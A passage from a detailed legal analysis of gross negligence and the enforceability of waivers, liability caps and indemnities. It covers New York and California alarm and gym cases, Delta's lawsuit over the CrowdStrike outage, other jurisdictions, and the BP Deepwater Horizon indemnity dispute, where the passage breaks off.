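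The phrase "as used elsewhere" matters because New York has more than one definition of gross negligence. The stricter test applies when a party alleges gross negligence to overcome a limit on liability in a commercial contract. In other settings, the state's courts have defined gross negligence as a failure to use even slight care, which is close to California's wording. A trial ruling published by New York Courts quotes both definitions and treats the second as a restatement of the first. The gallery's case suggests that they differ, and that a company can be grossly negligent for some purposes in New York while its waiver still holds.

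*Sommer* is also hard to reconcile with *Consumers Distributing Co. v. Baker*, a 1994 ruling by a lower New York court, the Appellate Division. The defendant's employee twice failed to respond to a signal of a possible burglary, despite hourly audible reminders. The court called this "clearly ordinary negligence" and dismissed the case. Yet the employee seems at least as careless as the dispatcher in *Sommer*, who misunderstood a phone call. The best explanation may be that a skyscraper fire can kill people, while a burglary usually causes only property loss.

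### What ADT and Diebold allegedly knew

The clearest example of conduct that meets New York's test comes from a bank burglary. Abacus Federal Savings Bank's Lower Manhattan branch had two alarm systems. ADT provided the main one and Diebold a backup, which was supposed to raise the alarm if ADT's failed. On a weekend in March 2004, burglars broke in through a back door and spent several hours cutting through the vault wall with blow torches. They took about $590,000 in cash and another $927,000 in property from customers' safe deposit boxes. Nobody called the police until an employee opened the branch on Monday.

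According to the bank, both companies had known for weeks or months that the equipment was malfunctioning. The bank's expert counted 17 telephone line failures in the three months before the burglary, as well as other events that looked like an intruder cutting the line. The bank said neither company investigated the faults or told anyone at the branch about them. Both contracts excluded liability for negligence and limited damages in all circumstances to $250.

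An intermediate court considered this ordinary negligence and dismissed the whole case. The state's highest court reversed part of that decision in *Abacus Fed. Sav. Bank v ADT Sec. Servs., Inc* (Ciparick, 2012). It contrasted the bank's allegations with those in *Gutter Furs*, where the fur dealer had complained only of a badly designed system that nobody inspected. The bank alleged that the companies knew their system was failing and left the bank to rely on it. If they had telephoned the branch, the bank could have hired a guard or moved the cash, and its claim of reckless indifference would have been much weaker.

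Only part of the bank's case survived. Its claims against Diebold failed because it had agreed to recover such losses only from its insurer. It also could not sue for what its customers lost from their boxes. Ciparick held that performing a contract with gross negligence is not by itself a separate tort. That left a claim against ADT for breach of contract, in which gross negligence could remove the $250 limit. She warned that the bank might fail to prove its allegations, or that ADT's evidence might make the warning signs look less significant.

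### The same facts under both tests

The alarm cases let us compare the two states' tests directly. The last column of the table is a prediction, since no California court decided these cases.

| Case | Alleged conduct | Result in New York | Probable result in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sommer* | An untrained dispatcher ignored fire signals after a confused call | A jury could find gross negligence | The same |
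| *Gutter Furs* | One motion detector per level instead of two, no shock sensor, no later inspection | Not gross negligence | Probably the same, because the company had taken some care |
| *Colnaghi* | A skylight that burglars were likely to use had no alarm | Not gross negligence | A jury might find an extreme departure |
| *Consumers Distributing* | An employee twice ignored a burglary signal despite hourly reminders | Not gross negligence | A jury might find a want of even scant care |
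| *Abacus* | Two companies knew of repeated failures, did not investigate and did not warn the bank | Enough to state a claim | The same |

California and New York are most likely to reach different results when the defendant was badly incompetent but there is little evidence that it knew about the danger. In California, an expert can help establish an extreme departure by explaining what competent companies do and how far the defendant fell short. Similar testimony was not enough to sustain the gallery's claim in New York.

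If the pharmacy hospital could show only that the developer sent out the update without testing it, its case might reach a jury in California. In New York, its case would be much stronger with evidence like the bank's, such as a month of reports from other hospitals that their cold stores were warming up, which the developer neither investigated nor passed on.

### How some care can defeat a claim

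Under California's definition, defendants can answer an accusation of gross negligence by showing that they took some care. Juries usually decide whether negligence was gross, but the appeal court in *Decker v. City of Imperial Beach* (1989) said that this is not always so. A surfer had drowned after getting tangled in a lobster trap line, and his parents criticised the rescue attempt. The rescuers had made a real effort to reach him, and a rescue can involve more than scant care even if it is badly planned.

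Two 2015 decisions in suits against the gym chain 24 Hour Fitness show the difference between ordinary and gross negligence. Both injured members had signed releases. In *Grebing v. 24 Hour Fitness USA*, a clip failed on a rowing machine and the handlebar hit a member's forehead. The gym had a technician whose job included inspecting and maintaining its machines, and other staff checked them when he was away. The court upheld the dismissal of the claim. A better inspection might have found the faulty clip, but the gym had a working system for finding faulty parts.

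In *Jimenez v. 24 Hour Fitness USA*, a woman fell backwards off a moving treadmill and hit her head on the steel foot of another machine. The gym had placed that machine less than four feet behind the treadmill. The manufacturer's instructions called for a clear safety zone of six feet, and an expert said this was also the industry standard. The appeals court reversed the dismissal because a jury could find that ignoring the safety zone was an extreme departure from ordinary care.

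The gym lost in *Jimenez* because, unlike in *Grebing*, its precautions were not aimed at the hazard that caused the injury, rather than because it took less care overall. Regular maintenance of a treadmill does not protect a person who falls off the back of it. It also helped Jimenez that the missing precaution was specific and written down, so the court could measure the gym's departure against it.

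Taking care against the right hazard is still not a complete defence. The Santa Barbara camp took more than scant care when it gave Katie Janeway her own trained counselor, yet the appeal court let the gross negligence claim go forward. The two halves of California's definition are alternatives, so a defendant that took some care can still lose if its conduct as a whole was an extreme departure. More extensive precautions do make an extreme departure harder to prove.

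### Negligence with an insulting adjective

Critics have long complained that gross negligence is not a real category. In the English case *Wilson v. Brett* (1843), a man who knew about horses agreed to ride one, unpaid, to show it to a possible buyer. He rode it on slippery ground, and it fell and was injured. One of the judges, Baron Rolfe, said he could see no difference between negligence and gross negligence, which was the same thing "with the addition of a vituperative epithet". The New York judges who enforced Mr. Perkins's railroad pass in 1862 raised much the same objection.

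New York's modern judges have answered Rolfe directly. In the gallery's case, the Court of Appeals wrote that gross negligence in this setting "differs in kind, not only degree" from ordinary negligence. It involves indifference to other people's rights, an attitude that a careless person may not have. This is a good reply to Rolfe, but it makes gross negligence nearly the same as recklessness and doesn't defend a middle category between carelessness and recklessness.

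California does have such a category, and there the difference is one of degree. Differences of degree can still be meaningful. Driving five miles an hour over the limit and driving fifty over are both speeding, but they are easy to tell apart. The two gym decisions suggest that judges can sometimes place the cases in between consistently, since the different results follow from facts that a gym could have identified in advance.

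The New York cases are less encouraging. In *Sommer*, the trial judge saw a misadventure, but two higher courts thought it could be gross negligence. In *Colnaghi*, the intermediate court let the claim proceed and the highest court dismissed it. In *Abacus*, the trial judge allowed the claim, the intermediate court dismissed it and the highest court restored part of it. If experienced judges disagree this often about the same evidence, a company cannot be confident how a court will judge its own conduct. However, appeals tend to involve close cases, so these disagreements probably make the test look less predictable than it is. Courts also reach firm findings after full trials, as a federal judge did against BP in 2014 over the Gulf of Mexico oil spill.

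### Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike

The most important software case so far concerns a faulty update to Falcon, a security program sold by CrowdStrike. Falcon works partly in the kernel, the core of a computer's operating system. An error there can crash the whole machine, whereas an error in an ordinary program usually stops only that program. CrowdStrike released the update on 19 July 2024, and it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Delta cancelled around 7,000 flights over five days, disrupting travel for about 1.3 million passengers.

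Delta Air Lines (2024) sued CrowdStrike in Georgia and put its out-of-pocket losses at more than $500 million. Delta alleges that the update would have crashed the first computer CrowdStrike tested it on, so a single test would have revealed the fault. It also alleges that CrowdStrike sent the update to all customers at once instead of starting with a small group, which Delta describes as standard practice in software development. Delta had not enabled automatic updates, and says CrowdStrike installed this one anyway.

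Other allegations concern CrowdStrike's state of mind. Delta Air Lines claims the company had already caused similar problems for other customers. Delta also says CrowdStrike designed Falcon to bypass Microsoft's testing and certification of software that runs in the kernel, so that it could release updates faster than its competitors. After the outage, CrowdStrike's president accepted a "Most Epic Fail" award at a hacking conference and said the company had done things "horribly wrong".

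CrowdStrike denied gross negligence, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reported, and blamed Delta's own computer systems for the slow recovery. In its motion to dismiss, which NBC Philadelphia described, CrowdStrike said that other airlines had recovered much faster and that Delta had turned down its help, with one Delta executive replying, "We are good for now." These points could substantially reduce the damages if a jury accepts them, but they concern what happened after the crash and have little to do with whether CrowdStrike took enough care before it.

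On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. She relied on Delta's allegations about missing tests and the lack of a staged release, and mentioned the president's remark. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes her as applying the "indulgent standards" for a motion to dismiss. In Georgia, a judge can dismiss a claim at this stage only if it is certain that the claimant could not win on any facts it might prove. The ruling therefore means that releasing software without a single test can be gross negligence, but it does not establish that CrowdStrike did so.

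News reports differed on how much of Delta's case had survived. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue much of it, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025) reported that the judge had dismissed most of it. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability and consumer protection claims, and the judge narrowed its fraud allegations. The gross negligence and computer trespass claims both went forward, and the gross negligence claim matters most for the contract.

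At trial, the parties would probably argue about how much care is enough. Georgia's code defines gross negligence as the absence of the care that every person of common sense, "however inattentive he may be", would take. This is much closer to California's test than to New York's. According to CrowdStrike's own review of the outage, an automated checker examined the update but passed it because of a bug. CrowdStrike can compare that check to the inspections in *Grebing*, which were real precautions that missed a fault. Delta can compare the missing test and missing staged release to the missing safety zone in *Jimenez*, since all were well-known precautions against the kind of accident that happened.

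Delta would find it harder to prove gross negligence in New York. Releasing an untested update resembles leaving the skylight unwired, a serious professional failure that may not show indifference to anyone's rights. Delta would have to rely more on the earlier incidents and the alleged evasion of Microsoft's certification, because they suggest that CrowdStrike knew the danger and accepted it for commercial reasons.

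### Whether the cap still applies

Even a finding of gross negligence might not get Delta its $500 million. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* (2025) reports that the companies' June 2022 contract limits their liability and rules out indirect and consequential damages. The Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) describes a letter in which CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, put the company's liability at less than $10 million. After the ruling, he said the contract would cap any remaining claims in the single-digit millions. If he is right, Delta can recover at most about 2% of what it says it lost.

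Georgia courts generally enforce limits on damages between sophisticated businesses, and they let a company contract out of liability for its own ordinary negligence. But they have refused to let exculpatory clauses cover gross negligence. Delta needs the court to treat a cap on damages like a full release. New York's highest court did so in *Abacus*, where neither the $250 limit nor the clause excluding liability altogether was enforceable against gross negligence.

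CrowdStrike also relied on Georgia's version of the economic loss rule, which restricts tort claims between parties to a contract. According to Transportation Today, Ellerbe found Delta's general arguments against the rule unpersuasive and wrote that two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have agreed to avoid it if they had wanted to. The article took the ruling as a sign that the cap would hold. That may be correct, but the passages it quotes are about whether the economic loss rule lets Delta sue in tort, which is a separate question from whether a valid claim of gross negligence would remove the cap.

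The two sides were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike (2026) reported on the quarter that ended on 30 April 2026, nearly a year after the ruling. The company said it might lose money on the claims arising from the outage but could not estimate how much. The most useful evidence on gross negligence will probably be CrowdStrike's testing records and any internal warnings about sending kernel updates to every customer at once.

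## Clauses and legal systems the rule does not reach

CrowdStrike is relying on a liability cap, and caps are the largest gap in the rule against waiving gross negligence. Most American courts will not let a contract eliminate liability for gross negligence, but they disagree about whether a contract can limit the amount owed. A few states have enforced even full waivers. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from this liability, and several foreign legal systems have different rules about what a contract can waive. A company can also leave its customers the right to sue but make suing slow or expensive.

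### What California left open about caps

New England Country Foods began selling barbecue sauce to the grocery chain Trader Joe's in 1999. In 2015 it hired VanLaw to make the sauce under a three-year contract that prohibited VanLaw from reverse-engineering it. According to the company, as the contract neared its end, VanLaw secretly promised Trader Joe's a copy of the sauce that it would sell to the chain directly. The company later found emails about the promise through a separate lawsuit. Trader Joe's ended its relationship with the company, VanLaw failed to reproduce the sauce, and customers could no longer buy it at Trader Joe's.

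The contract barred recovery of lost profits, which were the brand's only loss. A federal appeals court asked the California Supreme Court whether section 1668 of the Civil Code permits a clause that limits but does not exclude damages for intentional harm. The section voids contracts that "exempt" a person from responsibility for wilful injury, and the trial court had applied that word only to complete releases. Liu disagreed, because a person can be exempt from part of a responsibility and because the section also covers contracts that have this aim "indirectly". He wrote that the legislature did not mean to let parties negotiate in advance how much they would pay to inflict wilful injury.

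VanLaw had also asked the court to consider that both sides were businesses that had bargained over the clause. Liu replied that this made no difference. The court had refused to examine the bargain for gross negligence in the Santa Barbara case, he reasoned, so it would be odd to do so for wilful injury. He described that 2007 decision as making waivers of gross negligence "categorically unenforceable", although the majority had said only that public policy "generally" barred them. Liu's description makes it harder for a company to argue for an exception, but it was a step in his reasoning about wilful injury, so a later court could still recognise one.

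His decision did not settle whether a contract can cap damages for gross negligence, but several passages suggest that it cannot. Liu wrote that courts usually treat limits and full releases alike, and he cited decisions from Nebraska and the District of Columbia that did so for gross negligence. He also approved of a California case in which farmers lost half a field after a seller capped its liability at the price of its tomato seeds, although it knew that the bag contained the wrong varieties.

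There are also good arguments for enforcing such a cap. Liu's main argument was about the word "exempt" in section 1668, but that section does not mention gross negligence. The rule on gross negligence comes from the common law, and a high cap might preserve a minimum standard of care well enough. The Nebraska decision concerned clauses that limited damages to a nominal sum. Liu also declined to overrule a case about an oil well blowout, where an appeal court upheld a limit on economic damages for ordinary negligence.

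The law firm Steptoe concluded that the earlier California decisions on negligence still apply. Sergei Tokmakov, a California lawyer who negotiates software contracts, calls gross negligence "the live question" in Terms.Law's *Liability Caps for SaaS Services After Recent California Case Law* (2026). He believes courts in 2024 and 2025 tended to enforce clear limits on liability for it between sophisticated businesses, but he names no decision that did so. He would not count on the trend continuing. A cap worth a small fraction of the foreseeable loss will probably fail in California, because it weakens the incentive to take care almost as much as a release would. The outcome for a large, negotiated cap is much less certain.

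California lets parties cap damages for a pure breach of contract, meaning a broken promise that violates no separate legal duty. The cap can apply even if the breach was deliberate and the motive was bad. If VanLaw's only wrong had been breaking its promise not to copy the sauce, the limit on damages would have been valid, subject to ordinary contract defences such as unconscionability, which protects people from extremely unfair terms.

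In the pharmacy example, the hospital has a plausible tort claim over its ruined medicines, so it can challenge the $400,000 cap. If the model had instead only made poor forecasts of how much medicine to order, causing the hospital to overspend, that would probably be a pure breach of contract, and the cap would hold however carelessly the developer had built the model.

### New York's line at nominal damages

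New York's highest court took a narrower view of the rule in the Part 60 case, which concerned a pool of home loans put together by Morgan Stanley companies. The investors' trustee alleged that the trust had lost nearly half a billion dollars, about half the loans' original balance. A consultant had examined at least 800 of the loans and found that none met the companies' promises about its quality. The contract's sole remedy was for the companies to fix or buy back defective loans, but an intermediate court had held that the trustee could claim more if it proved gross negligence.

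Fahey and the majority reversed that ruling. The court's earlier cases had all involved clauses that excluded liability altogether or limited it to at most $250. He held that in a pure contract case, gross negligence defeats only clauses that excuse the party at fault completely or leave the other side a nominal sum.

Fahey's reasoning also relied partly on the word "exempt", which appears in the Restatements. He concluded that the word suggested total immunity because the online Merriam-Webster dictionary gave "immunity" as a meaning of "exemption". Five years later, Liu cited the same dictionary's definition of "exempt" as free from "some liability" and reached the opposite conclusion.

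The two judges' more important disagreement was about the rule's purpose. Fahey thought it was to stop a wrongdoer from escaping all liability and leaving the victim uncompensated. A substantial remedy, negotiated between sophisticated parties, avoids both results. Liu objected to letting anyone set a price for wrongdoing in advance, though he was writing about wilful injury, where that objection is strongest.

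Judge Rivera, dissenting in part, argued that the New York ruling weakened the deterrent against gross negligence in a market whose failures had contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. She also thought courts should compare an agreed remedy with the actual loss. Fahey answered that the trustee was suing only for the trust's losses and that the remedy would cover them, since Morgan Stanley had conceded it would pay the repurchase price even for loans that no longer existed. This is a good answer on the facts of the case, but it does not justify enforcing a cap at one year's fees, which may leave most of a customer's loss uncompensated. Fahey's holding nevertheless seems to protect such a cap.

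Lower New York courts had been more generous to claimants. In *Soja v. Keystone Trozze, LLC* (2013), where the contract capped liability at the fees paid, the court said that gross negligence defeats limits on liability as well as full waivers. In 2019 another court let the company COPASA pursue a gross negligence claim against the Bank of Nova Scotia, which had advised it on a road project in Chile. The bank's financial model had counted tolls from the start of the contract instead of from the road's predicted opening, an $80 million mistake. Commercial Division Blog's *Questions of Fact Preclude Dismissal of Gross Negligence Claim* (2019) reports that the bank's fee could not exceed $975,000, and the New York Real Estate Journal adds that the contract limited the bank's liability for negligence to half its fee.

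Half the maximum fee is $487,500, far more than the $250 in the alarm contracts but about 0.6% of the mistake. Fahey did not give a formula for deciding when a cap is nominal or say whether a court should look at the amount itself or its share of the loss.

He also left open cases where the claim is in tort, or on the border between tort and contract, as in the skyscraper fire case. The pharmacy hospital would therefore try to show that the developer owed it a duty of care separate from the contract, perhaps because failures in a pharmacy's software endanger patients. If the hospital couldn't show this, the $400,000 cap would apply even if the developer had been grossly negligent.

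### States that have enforced full waivers

The decisions that enforce full waivers support a rival rule less than they first appear to. The four motor racing cases that the California Supreme Court noted in 2007 came from Florida, Illinois, New Hampshire and Pennsylvania.

The Florida case, *Theis v. J & J Racing Promotions*, arose from the death of Guy Theis III, who was leading a sprint car race when he ran into a car doing test laps on the same track. For the purposes of the appeal, the organisers accepted that letting that car onto the track was gross negligence. Campbell (1990) held that the release still protected them because it covered "negligence" without qualification, and so included both simple and gross negligence. He was interpreting the wording of the release and did not discuss whether public policy should limit its effect.

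Florida's statute on motorsport releases now defines negligence to exclude gross negligence and recklessness (Florida Senate). In a case described by the law firm Marshall Dennehey (2019), a woman died in a restricted area of a speedway, and the appeals court relied on that definition to hold that her release did not bar a gross negligence claim. Racetracks can therefore no longer rely on Campbell, which was itself a racetrack case, though other Florida businesses may still be able to.

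In 1981, John Barnes was practising for a kart race in New Hampshire when he came around a blind turn and hit a disabled kart. No flagman was there to warn him. He had signed a release while in line to pay, and had read only the top part. King (1986), in *Barnes & a. v. New Hampshire Karting Association, Inc*, enforced the release because racing was not an essential service and nobody had forced Barnes to take part. Barnes cited cases from other states that refused to enforce waivers of gross negligence. King found them irrelevant because New Hampshire does not recognise gross negligence as a separate basis for a lawsuit.

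King also wrote that New Hampshire generally prohibits exculpatory contracts, and that a defendant must show that its contract is consistent with public policy. A company there can therefore enforce a waiver of gross negligence, but only if it could enforce a waiver of ordinary negligence in the same transaction. Barnes's wife, Virginia, could continue with her own claim.

The clearest example of a court enforcing a waiver of gross negligence is the Illinois racetrack case *Maness v. Santa Fe Park Enterprises* (1998), because the release explicitly named gross negligence. The decision is hard to reconcile with the Illinois Supreme Court's 1865 refusal to let the terms of a free pass excuse a railroad from liability for gross negligence. The courts may have reached different results because railroads provide a public service, whereas going to a racetrack is optional.

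In 1985, a Pennsylvania appeal court held that a racing release for negligence also covered gross negligence. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court (2019) took the opposite view in *Feleccia v. Lackawanna College*, which concerned a release of "any and all liability" that a college required its football players to sign. The college had hired two people as athletic trainers although it knew they lacked the required licences, then renamed them "first responders" without changing their job descriptions. They were the only people on hand to treat players at a 2010 tryout where two players were hurt, and they told one of the injured players to go back to practice when he felt better.

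The court held that the release barred the players' claims of ordinary negligence but not of gross negligence. Pennsylvania already refused to enforce waivers of recklessness because they would remove the incentive to meet minimal safety standards. The court thought the same concern applied to an extreme departure from ordinary care, even if the person at fault had not consciously ignored the risk. It admitted that gross negligence was "a rather amorphous concept", but said that trial judges routinely apply it and that a tailored instruction can help a jury.

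Two years later the same court went further, ruling that a rider in a charity bike ride could not release Philadelphia from its duty to repair the streets (Dougherty, 2021). The release therefore did not protect the city even from liability for ordinary negligence in those repairs.

Texas courts are divided on whether a release of negligence claims also bars claims for gross negligence. Some hold that it does, because they treat gross negligence as an aggravated version of the same claim. Others disagree, including the Dallas appeal court, which in 2013 enforced a release against an ordinary negligence claim but let the gross negligence claim continue (Dallas Appellate Blog, *Pre-Injury Release Effective with Respect to Defendant's Own Negligence*, 2013). The Texas Supreme Court had not ruled on the question, according to the legal site Recreation Law's review of a later case.

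Bassel (2023), in *Sheri Hill v. Fitness International, LLC D/B/A L.A. Fitness*, joined what he called the majority of Texas appeal courts in ruling that a release did not bar a gross negligence claim. The claimant was a gym member who had slipped on water in a locker room eight years after signing the release. The decision carries less weight because the gym had conceded the point. The release also named "active or passive negligence" but not gross negligence, so the case does not show what would happen if a Texas company listed gross negligence expressly.

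### Delaware's exception for directors

Delaware allows a company to excuse its directors in advance from paying damages for gross negligence. This exception followed *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a lawsuit by shareholders of Trans Union, whose chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, had arranged to sell the company for $55 a share. The board approved the sale after a two-hour meeting and a twenty-minute oral presentation, without reading the merger agreement or seeing a study of the company's value. Although the price was well above the market price, Delaware's Supreme Court held that the directors had been grossly negligent and exposed them to personal liability.

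The following year, Delaware's legislature added section 102(b)(7) to its corporation law. A company's charter can now free its directors from paying damages to the company and its shareholders for breaches of the duty of care, including grossly negligent ones. The charter cannot excuse disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law or improper personal benefits. In 2022 the legislature extended the option to senior officers, but only for claims that shareholders bring directly, so officers can still owe damages to the company.

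This exception is large, but it does not affect anyone outside the company. A patient injured by a product can still sue the company, whatever its charter says. The exception also does not protect directors who are too passive. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the board of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, a failure that can amount to bad faith, which a charter cannot excuse.

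### England and the civil codes

English courts never adopted the American rule against waiving liability for gross negligence. In *Armitage v. Nurse* (1997), the Court of Appeal enforced a clause in a teenager's trust that excused the trustees from liability for any loss unless they had committed "actual fraud". Lord Justice Millett held that a trust cannot exist unless its trustees must act honestly and in good faith, but that it can excuse them from liability for negligence, including gross negligence. He treated the difference between negligence and gross negligence as one of degree, much as Baron Rolfe had in the case of the injured horse.

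In business contracts, the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 bars a business from excluding or restricting its liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. It can exclude or restrict liability for other losses only if the term is reasonable. When a term caps damages at a fixed sum, a court must consider what resources the business had to pay a larger claim and whether it could have bought insurance. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 covers consumer contracts.

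The English approach is stricter than California's for bodily injury and sometimes more lenient for financial loss. The Act also applies to local authorities, so an English city could not have enforced a release against a family like the Janeways even if the city had been only ordinarily negligent. But two companies might validly agree to exclude liability for grossly negligent damage to property, if the term was reasonable.

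German law treats negotiated contracts and standard terms differently. Section 276 of the Civil Code bars a party from excluding liability in advance for its own intentional wrongdoing, but not for gross negligence, so two parties who truly negotiate a clause can exclude liability for gross negligence. Under Section 309, standard terms, which one side drafts for repeated use, cannot exclude or limit liability for gross negligence, or for injury to life, body or health caused by any negligence. Section 309 applies directly to consumer contracts, but German courts generally reach similar results between businesses under a broader fairness test.

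Three other civil codes keep the Roman link between gross fault and intentional wrongdoing, and all three cover caps as well as full waivers. Article 1229 of Italy's code voids advance agreements that exclude or limit liability for intentional wrongdoing or gross fault. It also voids them for breaches of duties that rest on public order, even if the fault was less serious. Quebec's article 1474 prohibits limits on liability for property damage caused by intentional or gross fault, and for bodily or moral injury regardless of the degree of fault. Louisiana, whose private law has French and Spanish roots, has a very similar rule in article 2004. If any of these codes governed the pharmacy contract and the developer had been grossly negligent, the hospital could ignore the $400,000 cap and claim its full $1 million.

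EU product liability law adds separate protection for people injured by defective products, which a contract cannot remove.

### Ways to weaken a claim without waiving it

A company that cannot waive gross negligence can still control where, when and how its customers sue. The most common method is an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private decision-maker. The customer keeps the claim, and the arbitrator is supposed to apply the same law. But if the arbitrator wrongly decides that a liability cap covers gross negligence, the customer can seldom get a court to correct the mistake. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act lets courts overturn an award on only a few narrow grounds, and that the parties cannot add legal error to them by contract. Terms.Law observes that whether a cap is ever tested in court often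 depends on the arbitration clause.

Arbitration clauses usually come with a class-action waiver, which requires each customer to bring a claim separately. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained that AT&T had charged them $30.22 in sales tax on phones it advertised as free. California courts had refused to enforce many such waivers, but the Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode the state's rule. Two years later, in *American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant*, the Court enforced a waiver against merchants who could each recover at most $38,549, although the expert evidence they needed would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

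Class-action waivers can matter more than a liability cap. If a grossly negligent software update costs each of 50,000 customers $300, their total loss is $15 million, but few will pay a lawyer to prove gross negligence when they each lost only $300. The waivers affect customers with large losses much less. Law firms have also learned to file thousands of individual arbitrations together, which can leave a company owing millions of dollars in fees.

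Contracts can also shorten the time for bringing a claim. New York lets parties agree in writing to a shorter period than the statutory one, and its courts have enforced limits of a year or less. This can be a serious obstacle in a gross negligence case, because the best evidence is often in the defendant's internal records, and a customer may not learn about ignored warnings until long after the accident. Texas, by contrast, voids contractual limits shorter than two years, and Florida voids any agreement that shortens the statutory period. England's 1977 Act treats a restrictive deadline like any other limit on liability, but expressly exempts written arbitration agreements.

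Finally, a company can choose which law governs the contract. Many American courts follow the Second Restatement of Conflict of Laws and respect the parties' choice unless it violates a fundamental policy of a state that has a materially greater interest in the dispute and whose law would otherwise apply. New York courts go further and, under a state statute, accept a choice of New York law in most commercial contracts worth at least $250,000, even if the deal has no connection to the state.

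Suppose the pharmacy hospital is in California and signs a two-year, $400,000 contract that chooses New York law and New York courts. The developer gains New York's stricter definition of gross negligence and Fahey's protection for caps, but not a full waiver, because New York courts also refuse to enforce those. New York courts often read choice-of-law clauses narrowly, so the hospital could argue that this one covers only contract claims and that California law still governs its tort claim. English law offers foreign companies a greater advantage, because the main limits in the 1977 Act do not apply when English law governs only because the parties chose it.

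The table compares how each legal system treats clauses that cover gross negligence. Where no leading decision settles the point, the entry says so.

| Jurisdiction | Full waiver | Cap | Is personal injury treated differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Unenforceable | Unsettled for tort claims; generally valid for a pure breach of contract | No general rule |
| New York | Unenforceable | Valid in pure contract cases if more than nominal; unsettled for tort claims | Only in some settings, such as gyms, where a statute also voids waivers of ordinary negligence |
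| Pennsylvania | Unenforceable | Not decided in *Feleccia* | No general rule |
| New Hampshire | Valid if the company could waive ordinary negligence | Probably the same | No general rule |
| Florida | Enforced in some cases | Enforced in a burglar alarm case | Motorsport releases cannot cover gross negligence |
| Illinois | Enforced in a racing case, but not on railroad passes | Not decided in those cases | No general rule |
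| Texas | Courts divided; most let the claim survive a release of negligence | Unsettled | No general rule |
| Delaware, for directors | Valid in a company's charter | Valid in a company's charter | Outsiders' injury claims are unaffected |
| England, business contracts | Valid for other losses if reasonable | Valid for other losses if reasonable | Yes, no waiver or cap even for ordinary negligence |
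| Germany | Valid if negotiated; void in standard terms | Valid if negotiated; void in standard terms | Yes, standard terms cannot limit liability even for ordinary negligence |
| Italy | Void | Void | Often, because many safety duties rest on public order |
| Quebec | Void | Void | Yes, no waiver or cap for any degree of fault |
| Louisiana | Void | Void | Yes, no waiver or cap for any degree of fault |

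## Indemnity and insurance for gross negligence

A company that cannot waive liability for its gross negligence can often arrange for someone else to pay for it. A customer may indemnify it against claims by injured outsiders, or an insurer may sell it similar protection. American courts enforce many of these agreements because the injured person can still recover full damages. But the careless company may then pay very little itself, which weakens its incentive to take care.

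### Why courts treat indemnity more leniently

The leading case is the New York Court of Appeals' *Austro v. Niagara Mohawk Power Corp* (1985). Weber Construction had agreed to indemnify Niagara Mohawk for bodily injuries that arose from Weber's work and were caused partly by Niagara Mohawk's negligence. Austro sued Niagara Mohawk, and the jury found the company grossly negligent. When Niagara Mohawk asked Weber to reimburse it, an intermediate court rejected the claim, relying on cases that stop a grossly negligent party from enforcing a waiver.

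The Court of Appeals reversed that decision. A waiver deprives the injured person of compensation, but Austro could collect from Niagara Mohawk whether or not Weber repaid it. The court held that public policy voids an indemnity only to the extent that it covers "the intentional causation of injury". It therefore awarded Niagara Mohawk the full amount without deciding whether the evidence supported the finding of gross negligence.

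New York courts (2018) applied the same rule to FDS, a company that argued it should not have to indemnify the monitoring firm Rapid Response because Rapid Response might have been grossly negligent. The court enforced the indemnity without sending that question to trial.

Contracts often use the word "indemnify" loosely, so courts look at what a clause does. If the pharmacy hospital promised to "indemnify" the developer against the hospital's own claim for spoiled medicines, the promise would be a release, and it would not protect the developer if the developer had been grossly negligent.

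The distinction makes sense if the rule against waivers exists to compensate victims, as Fahey thought in the home loan case, but it is much harder to defend if the rule exists to deter extreme carelessness. In the pharmacy example, the indemnity weakens the developer's incentive to be careful more than the release does, because it covers the larger claim, yet courts are more willing to enforce the indemnity.

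One answer to this objection is that indemnity shifts the cost to the party that gives it, who then has a reason to insist on care. That may work on a building site, where a contractor can see what is going on, but a hospital can seldom inspect an AI model well enough to know whether an update is safe. Another answer, from the contract treatise Williston, is that refusing indemnity often leaves the victim uncompensated. This is true only if the wrongdoer cannot pay, because a solvent company owes its victims the same amount whether or not anyone reimburses it.

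Some legislatures have restricted indemnities that courts would otherwise enforce. New York's construction statute voids a promise to indemnify someone for injuries that their own negligence helped to cause, even if that negligence was ordinary. An agreement like Weber's would probably fail under that statute today. The statute expressly exempts insurance contracts. Louisiana's legislature invalidated certain indemnities in oil and gas contracts because it believed that oil companies had too much bargaining power over their contractors.

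### What BP owed Transocean and Halliburton

The most important test of these rules in a catastrophe followed the blowout of BP's Macondo well beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. The explosion and fire killed eleven people and sank the rig, and about 3.19 million barrels of oil escaped over the next three months. BP operated the well, Transocean supplied the rig and its crew, and Halliburton did the cementing.

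A drilling contract from 1998 had already divided the risks between the companies. Transocean took responsibility for pollution that started at or above the water's surface, for injuries to its crew and for the loss of its rig. BP took responsibility for other pollution, including oil from the well itself. Under the contract, these indemnities applied to every kind of negligence, whether "active, passive or gross".

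Transocean demanded that BP cover the pollution claims against it. BP argued that public policy did not allow an indemnity for gross negligence. Judge Carl Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana ruled on the dispute in *Order and Reasons* (2012), more than two years before he decided whether anyone had been grossly negligent.

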